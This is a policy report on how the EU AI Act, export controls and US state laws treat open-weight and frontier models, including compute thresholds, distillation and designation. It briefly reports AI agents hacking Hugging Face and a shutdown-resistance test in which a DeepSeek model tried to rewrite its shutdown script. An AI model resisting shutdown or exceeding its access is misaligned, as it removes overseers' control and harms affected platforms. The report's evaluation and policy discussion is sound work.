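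DeepSeek's MIT licence is about as permissive as a licence can be. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company still uses it for most of its open weights. A successor trained with three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.1 would lose the exemption even if it were released under the same licence.

Kimi K2 is the hardest case because Moonshot, a Chinese company, added a clause to the MIT licence. The clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The guidelines allow attribution but reject restrictions on use that depend on the number of users. The clause is probably acceptable, since it only requires large companies to display a label, not to get permission or pay. OSI has not approved the modified licence, and that is enough to keep Kimi K2 outside the OSAID.

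OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At the processors' full rated 16-bit speed, that would be at most about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI published the weights but described the training data only in general terms and did not release its training code. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot largely did the same, so all four companies' releases fail the OSAID.

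Only Olmo 3 meets both definitions. Ai2 published its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights, but in Europe it gets no broader an exemption than OpenAI gets for gpt-oss. Ai2 still has to fill in the summary template for data that anyone can download. Open Future warned in 2023 that the exemption would reward a licence and not transparency, and these results support that warning.

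### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, held informal talks with developers instead. In March 2026, one of its officials complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory data summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

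On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained its formal powers. It can demand information, inspect models, fine providers, and require them to reduce risks or to withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says it will use these powers where talks are not enough. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules did not change this date. But models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That group includes Llama 4, Kimi K2 and Mistral Small 3.2, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

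The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggested. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it saw the requests from the providers' side. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

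The copyright questions matter most for open developers. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. The open-source exemption does not cover copyright compliance or the training-data form, so an open licence is no defence. A company that ignores a formal request gets another one and then risks a fine for not answering.

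Since then the AI Office has concentrated on closed models because of several incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents went out of control and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the EU could "even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

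*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that whether the strictest duties apply depends on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. This concern is greater for exempt developers, because they must notify the Commission if they cross 10^25 FLOP but do not have to keep the technical file that would record their training compute.

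### Openness in export controls

The United States briefly used openness to help decide which AI models its export controls covered. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The department reasoned that restricting those closed models would achieve little when anyone could download an equally powerful one.

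Under that rule, Meta could have posted an open-weight model of any size online for anyone to download, including in China, while Anthropic would have needed permission to move a comparable closed model to a data centre in many countries. The department judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

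In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, including language models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Moving a restricted model onto servers abroad would need approval, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

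The Chinese draft would therefore let a developer keep the foreign users of models it has already published, but its next model would still have to go through the government, on easier terms if it is open. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The announcement showed developers that the state expects them to seek its approval, even though foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models.

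China's leadership was meanwhile promoting open models abroad. In September, Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The summit's joint declaration left the proposal out (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS*).

### American frontier laws make no exception

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes putting the weights online. A developer has to publish the same report before releasing weights as before selling access to the model. The law also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft, which implies that some developers will release theirs.

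New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow California's law, also has no exemption for open models. Biden's 2023 executive order had none either, but it commissioned a study of models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting these models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

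The American laws and the AI Act differ less in practice than they appear to. An open developer below both compute thresholds has light duties in Europe and none under these state laws. A developer above both thresholds is regulated whether or not its licence is open.

### Who gains from Chinese open-weight models

European negotiators wrote the exemption with European start-ups in mind, but the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and part of the exemption removes this duty. That part makes no difference to Mistral, which is based in Paris, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would need a representative if their models did not qualify. When a company has no representative, the authorities have no designated contact for it in the EU, which makes it harder to question the company and collect fines.

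European customers gain as well. Huxiu reports that Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% by moving entirely from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. Another motive is reliable access. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company's Fable 5 model went offline worldwide for a short time. The outage would not have affected a company running a model it had downloaded.

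An exempt developer does not owe these customers the documentation that a closed competitor must provide, so a bank that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded model may have to test the model itself. In *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, Hodge (2026) reports that regulators worry some companies do not know what they are using, because software sold as "open-source" may rely heavily on Chinese models.

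The AI Act sets no parameter count above which developers owe the full systemic-risk duties. Parameter count is only one of the factors the Commission may weigh when it designates a model. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but is at about a third of the compute threshold, because it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Huxiu nevertheless tells its readers that developers of leading Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more owe the full duties, whether or not the models are open. A Chinese company that followed this advice would take on duties it may not have.

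### Innovation and the problem of recall

The first argument for lighter rules is that people who download a model's weights can use it independently. Researchers can also examine the model directly, and security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems.

These arguments for open weights support the exemption only if documentation requirements would otherwise stop developers from publishing weights, and there is reason to doubt that. Meta released Llama 4 with its user cap eight months after the AI Act entered into force, which suggests that the cap mattered more to Meta than the paperwork it might have avoided by dropping it. The exemption probably matters more to small laboratories without legal departments, whose models usually pose little risk.

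The case against excusing open developers begins with the fact that nobody can take back published weights. The Commission can order a provider to stop distributing a model and can press hosting platforms to remove it, but it cannot reach copies on private computers. Its strongest power, the recall that Regnier mentioned in September, works on a model that runs on the provider's own servers but hardly works on one that thousands of people have downloaded. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version, but people who want the flaw can keep using the old one.

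Companies that run a model on their own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, but these filters do not come with the weights. In November 2026 Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, tested a DeepSeek model in a scenario where it could interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite the shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. The test does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it shows that an evaluation of the hosted version may reveal little about the downloaded one.

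About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that treats the two versions separately. Permission to offer a model online no longer covers releasing its weights, and the company will test without the external filters every model it is considering for open release. It compares each model with the best existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

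| Tier | Ability in a given area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed leaders | Risk analysis, mitigation, testing without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed leaders | As a rule none, unless analysis shows a safety margin below the company's red lines |

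The policy is voluntary and relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The committee that approves releases includes the company's managers, safety staff and legal staff.

DeepSeek's tiers share a premise with the American export rule of 2025, that a release adds little danger if something as good is already available. This is reasonable for a single decision, but over a series of decisions, each release of a stronger model raises the level below which everyone else can publish under the standard procedure. If releasing the strongest model was a mistake, it cannot be undone. For example, if one developer released a model that could seriously help with a biological weapon, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would fall into L1 for that area.

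The benefits of openness are a fair reason to excuse developers of modest models from some documentation, which is roughly what the AI Act does, but a poor reason to excuse anyone from testing a model that might be dangerous. Testing open weights is useful only before release. The Act keeps the testing duty for models with systemic risk, so its protection depends heavily on whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers the right models.

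## 2025–2026: Models that compute thresholds miss or catch by mistake

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only GPT-4 and a handful of rivals exceeded it. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed it and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 during 2025. Meanwhile, developers were learning to build strong models with much less compute. A fixed threshold can therefore cover an unremarkable model and leave out a better one.

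### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals).

The forecast begins with the total compute that the industry will spend on AI. One estimate, from a detailed analysis of chip supply and data centre construction, has this total growing 3.4-fold a year. The record of 2017–2023 suggests 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the lower figure three times as much weight:

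(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

It then assumes that developers use 40% of the compute to train models they release, dropping to 30% in 2027 and 2028, and the rest to answer users and run research experiments. It divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that each used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

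Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come close to it. The median scenario continues past trends, which implies a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

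| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario.

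Both forecasts count the "notable" models in Epoch AI's database, not regulated models. Notable models stand out for their citations, cost, popularity or performance. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. A similar gap should appear at 10^25 FLOP as the leading models move further above that threshold. The forecasts may also include models that aren't regulated, because the AI Act doesn't apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.

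The number of companies will also be smaller than the number of models. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, are one entry. The European Commission's guidelines similarly count everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Even so, the EU's system was designed for fewer companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, tells providers how to meet the systemic-risk duties. The independent experts who chaired its drafting said in July 2025 that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. A company that signs must confirm a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It must also fully assess the model's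 systemic risks before release. Google can do that work more easily than a start-up whose model is two years behind Google's.

If the law covers many ordinary models, the regulator's staff also have less time for the dangerous ones. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, even assuming that the law would cover only the leading companies.

The threshold covers some models for longer than it should, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute and released it in July 2024, when it was among the strongest models available. Because it came out before August 2025, Meta generally has until August 2027 to comply. By then the model will be far behind the leading models, but the presumption of systemic risk will still apply unless Meta persuades the Commission otherwise.

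### A strong model below the threshold

In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although Meta had used almost twelve times as much compute. Based on compute alone, the EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B carries systemic risk but makes no such presumption about the stronger V3.

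The result depends on V3's mixture-of-experts design. The European Commission's guidelines give a version of the formula that uses the total number of parameters, but only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer has to count the operations the computer actually performs. Using V3's total parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, so the presumption would have applied to a dense model with the same number of parameters and the same training text.

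*Algorithmic efficiency* means getting the same ability from less compute. Besides changing the architecture, developers can select better training text or improve the procedure that adjusts the weights. Some savings don't affect a model's legal status. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process on the same chips. This made training cheaper, but the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

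Even steady progress would soon make a threshold out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over three years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without falling under the European presumption. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this as a particular problem for thresholds written into statutes.

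### What the Commission counts

Under the guidelines, a developer counts only the computation that directly changes the weights when checking whether a model reaches 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for a general-purpose model. When checking whether the model reaches 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which it may carry systemic risk, the developer counts all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions.

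| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| The earlier training of any weights the developer builds on | Training the larger model used in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

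*Synthetic data is* training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute total includes the computation used to generate all 100. Excluding safety tests from the total is sensible, because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

The rule on distillation leaves a much larger gap. Imagine a large model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. A company has it write a trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private, and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on it. Generating text requires only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter for each token:

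- Generating the text: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the small model: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

The total that counts towards systemic risk is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the threshold. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model does not count, even though the small model gets much of its ability from the large one. If somebody had already published the text, the company could also leave out the compute used to generate it.

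The small model also falls below the 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model, since only the 6 × 10^22 FLOP of its own training changed its weights. But the company would be unwise to rely on the compute figure, because the Commission can still consider what the model can do.

Lawyers have found these rules confusing. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that distilled and quantised models must both count the compute used for the original model. A *quantised* model is a copy with its weights stored less precisely to save memory. The advice fits the rule on existing weights for quantised models, but for distilled models it conflicts with the guidelines, which expressly exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

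If the larger model's training compute also counted, any small model trained on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP model would inherit that total and be presumed to pose systemic risk, however little it had learned. Developers of these small models often couldn't calculate the total anyway, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their closed models. Someone would still have to test the small model to find out how much ability it had gained, because neither way of counting measures that.

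### Compute spent while answering

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before it answers. The computation used to train it to do this counts towards the threshold, but not the computation it later uses to respond to each user, known as *inference compute*.

A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token performs about 7.4 × 10^10 floating-point operations (FLOP) to generate each one, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much. The longer attempt may solve a difficult problem that the shorter one does not, even though the weights and training compute are the same.

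A law could hardly add the compute used to run a model to the training total. The developer doesn't know before release how long users will run the model, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it for as long as they can pay for the processors. Two customers could also use very different amounts of compute with the same model, so it would have no single figure to compare with a threshold.

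Providers that sign the European Commission's code of practice must consider the computing resources available when a model is in use, and may treat a rise in inference compute as a trigger for further testing. This helps with models that the law already covers, but more inference compute does not move a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP into the systemic-risk category.

More of the industry's compute may also go uncounted. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that 60% of AI compute already goes to something other than training released models, and that the share will be 70% in 2027.

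### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the one-third rule will turn companies that alter someone else's model into providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A third of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company fine-tuning all of the model's parameters would have to train on about 4.9 trillion tokens to use that much. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, already a large specialised dataset, would take about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original total.

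Suppose a company goes much further and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify DeepSeek-V3. It would become the provider of a general-purpose model, but its duties would cover only the modification. It would document its changes and summarise the data it added, and DeepSeek would remain responsible for the rest. The new model's cumulative total would be 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because the training behind the existing weights counts. The EU would presume systemic risk only if the company added about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to V3, twice what DeepSeek used for pre-training.

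The European Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of new text. With a fixed amount, a company might become a provider by making a modest change to a very large model, while another could transform a small model without becoming one.

However, the modifier needs to know how much compute the original model took, and many developers keep that secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so the limit is 3.3 × 10^22. Had DeepSeek published nothing from which to estimate V3's compute, its modifiers would have faced a limit more than thirty times lower. For a systemic-risk model trained with an undisclosed 10^26 FLOP, the limit would fall tenfold,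 to 3.3 × 10^24. Downstream companies therefore take on more duties when the original developer keeps its compute secret.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the criterion forward-looking. It assumes that modifications using less compute won't change a model's abilities or risks enough to matter. That seems reasonable when a bank trains a model on its own documents, but not when someone removes a model's safeguards.

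### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants evidence about what the model can do, such as benchmark results. If training has not finished, the provider can send forecasts based on how smaller versions performed. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the amount and selection of training data, and the tools the model will be able to use.

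The standard of proof is high, since the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. But the capability level that a model has to stay below rises over time. The guidelines state that "high-impact capabilities" are not a fixed level, and that the Commission will compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

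These rules should help a European start-up that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The model would be barely over the threshold, and the start-up could point to competitors' models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and scored much higher. The same evidence would have been far less persuasive in 2023.

The start-up would still have the full duties while it waited, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission to answer. The start-up would have a right to see a draft of any rejection and respond to it. If the Commission accepted the arguments, the duties would end on the day it told the start-up. The start-up would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, for example if further training made the model much better, and the Commission could then reverse its decision.

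The procedure works poorly for older models. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, when the model is usually new. If the model was one of the leaders then, the arguments fail, and the guidelines describe no later procedure for showing that competitors have overtaken it. By contrast, if the Commission individually designated a model that never crossed the threshold, its provider can request a reassessment after six months.

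The drafters of the code of practice asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. That would correct only individual cases of over-inclusion, because providers have little reason to tell the Commission that their small models are dangerous.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also tests a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In the forecast's median case, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The count stays roughly level because the threshold rises with the compute used in the largest run.

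A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number. It is also close to the 5 to 15 providers that the code's drafters had in mind, although some providers would release more than one model. Unlike Hooker's proposed percentage rule, this rule wouldn't cover more models just because developers had released many small ones.

As under Hooker's rule, a developer's status would depend on its competitors. Each time one company set a new record for training compute, it would release some of its rivals from regulation. A developer might not know about a competitor's larger run, since Epoch AI can count only models that developers have made public. The regulator would need confidential reports from the largest companies and would have to announce the resulting threshold.

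A moving threshold would also miss DeepSeek-V3. In 2023, a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute was about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek later used for V3. Once the largest runs passed 10^26 FLOP, the moving threshold would have been above 10^25, and an efficient model would have been even further below it.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the category is for. If legislators want to examine abilities that nobody has yet studied, the threshold should rise with the most capable models, and the category can exclude a model that only matches last year's best. If they want to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a relative threshold, like Hooker's percentage, would stop covering dangerous models just as they became common.

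A relative threshold is therefore better than a fixed one for the first purpose but worse for the second, so lawmakers who care about both would need a separate test for dangerous abilities.

### Capability tests and designation

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two ways to write a capability test into law. Legislators can name specific, objective measures, such as a benchmark score, or they can describe the ability in general terms and let a regulator or court decide whether a model has it. Specific measures suit regulations, which an agency can revise as models improve, and general descriptions suit statutes.

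A test of ability would have shown the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that compute did not. It would also apply to distilled models and could account for long reasoning. But a company does not know a model's scores until it has trained it, and by then it's too late to impose duties on the training itself, such as protecting the weights from theft. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing leading models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to score badly.

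The EU AI Act already allows for capability tests. One of its recitals says thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, abilities and systemic risk. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on how to measure compute, classify models and assess what they can do (European Commission, 2025).

The same research centre has proposed measuring *reach*, the number of people who use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A fault in a model with a hundred million users can affect a whole society even if the model is not especially capable. Reach is a poor measure of other dangers, because one skilled user may be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. It is also hard to measure for open-weight models, because developers cannot see who runs them on private computers.

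Until the Commission adopts general tests, it can designate models one at a time, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel has started work. Uuk reports that its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, took part in a meeting of the AI Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

Designation is the EU's best way to regulate an efficient model such as V3, because it doesn't depend on compute. But it is slow, since officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and write a decision that could survive in court. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. That may be soon enough for a model kept on the provider's own servers, but if the provider has already published the weights, thousands of people will have downloaded them before it has to test for dangerous abilities.

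A lower compute threshold with a quick exemption process would avoid the delay. If the EU presumed systemic risk from 3 × 10^24 FLOP, V3 would have been covered before release, and its provider would have had to argue that the model posed no such risk. But far more companies would have to notify the Commission, and most of their models would be harmless. This would be tolerable only if the Commission answered objections within weeks and suspended the heavier duties in the meantime, which it does not do now.

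### Who may change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to update the thresholds, but the Commission judges when an update is necessary. It explained in March 2025 that it can change the threshold value or add other thresholds. The European Parliament and the Council can each block the resulting delegated act within three months, and they can extend that period by another three.

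The Commission has used none of this. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments on an update at a meeting on 18 September (Bertuzzi, 2025). France, Germany and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plan to simplify the EU's digital rules.

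In February 2026, an internal list of the European Commission's plans made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission was therefore more willing to consider relief for companies above the threshold than to work on the criteria that could bring capable models below it under the rules. In July, the consolidated Act still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

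Raising the threshold once would keep the number of models above it low only for a short time. Raising it to 10^26 in April 2025 would have cut that number from about 30 to two. By the end of 2028, the median forecasts put 165 models above the old threshold and 81 above 10^26. The increase would mainly help companies with models between the old and new thresholds, while developers of the very largest models would gain nothing.

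Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP also has drawbacks, but it gives companies some certainty. A provider planning a training run knows that reaching the threshold will bring extra duties. If the Commission raised it, a provider that had already paid for compliance would see its competitors excused from those duties.

South Korea adopted the higher compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. A presidential decree sets the threshold, so the government can update it without returning to the National Assembly. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both well below the threshold.

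American federal agencies have less freedom to change a threshold. An agency can normally regulate only where a statute authorises it, and its rules may clarify a statutory definition but generally may not override it. If Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into a law and said nothing about changing it, an agency could not lower the number to cover a more efficient model. President Biden's executive order required the Department of Commerce to update the technical criteria regularly, but that requirement ended when his successor revoked the order.

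Congress could instead leave "frontier model" vague and expect an agency to fill in the details. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* names two developments in the courts that make this riskier. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron deference*, under which federal judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

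If an agency defined frontier models as those above 10^26 FLOP and then lowered the threshold to 10^25, a company newly covered by the law could argue in court that its model was not at the frontier in the ordinary sense of the word. It could also argue that Congress would never have handed over control of such an important industry without saying so. The agency might win, but the case could take years, and the technology would change again in that time. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly letting the agency change the threshold and listing the factors it must consider, much as EU legislators did in Article 51(3).

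## 2025–2026: "Frontier developer" in American state laws and federal bills

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so American states wrote the first binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws now define a *frontier developer* as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a *large frontier developer* and has more duties. The main federal proposals of mid-2026 kept the compute threshold but changed the revenue threshold.

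### California adds a revenue test

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. A California Assembly committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown mechanism before they began training, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they do about risk.

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other major changes. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much compute on the model, or intends to. If a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to modify it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the company supplied less than a fifth of that, so on a natural reading of the law it has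 no duties. The original developer has none either, because its own run stayed below the threshold. The law does not mention distillation, so only the compute used to train a distilled model itself counts.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its weights and decides whether to use a model internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

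Senator Scott Wiener's bill was broader before legislators amended it to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so companies between the two figures do not have to write a framework. They also excluded models below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The original bill would have let the state attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Under the amended version, California's technology department sends the legislature recommendations every year, and only a new statute can bring an efficient model below the compute threshold into the category.

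Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. In the same statement, it praised the exemptions for start-ups and noted that the duties would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. The law therefore required little change from its supporters, and it obliged competitors to publish similar documents.

Large frontier developers can comply with California's SB 53 in different levels of detail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Being a large frontier developer in California is therefore not very burdensome, at least for a company content to do the minimum.

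The revenue test uses a company's revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not have the additional duties until 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists which companies the law should apply to among the decisions California still has to make that will shape its policy for years.

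### New York replaces spending with revenue

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from these at a cost above $5 million. Its duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. These developers had to write a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

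Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it close to California's law. The March 2026 amendments dropped the $100 million cost test, removed coverage of distilled models, adopted the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced the ban on releasing dangerous models with disclosure duties like California's.

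These changes added duties for some companies and removed duties for others. A start-up that spends $84 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have been exempt under the first version because the training run cost too little, but it is now a frontier developer with the basic duties. A start-up that spends $140 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have had every duty under the first version, but it now has only the basic ones if its revenue is below $500 million.

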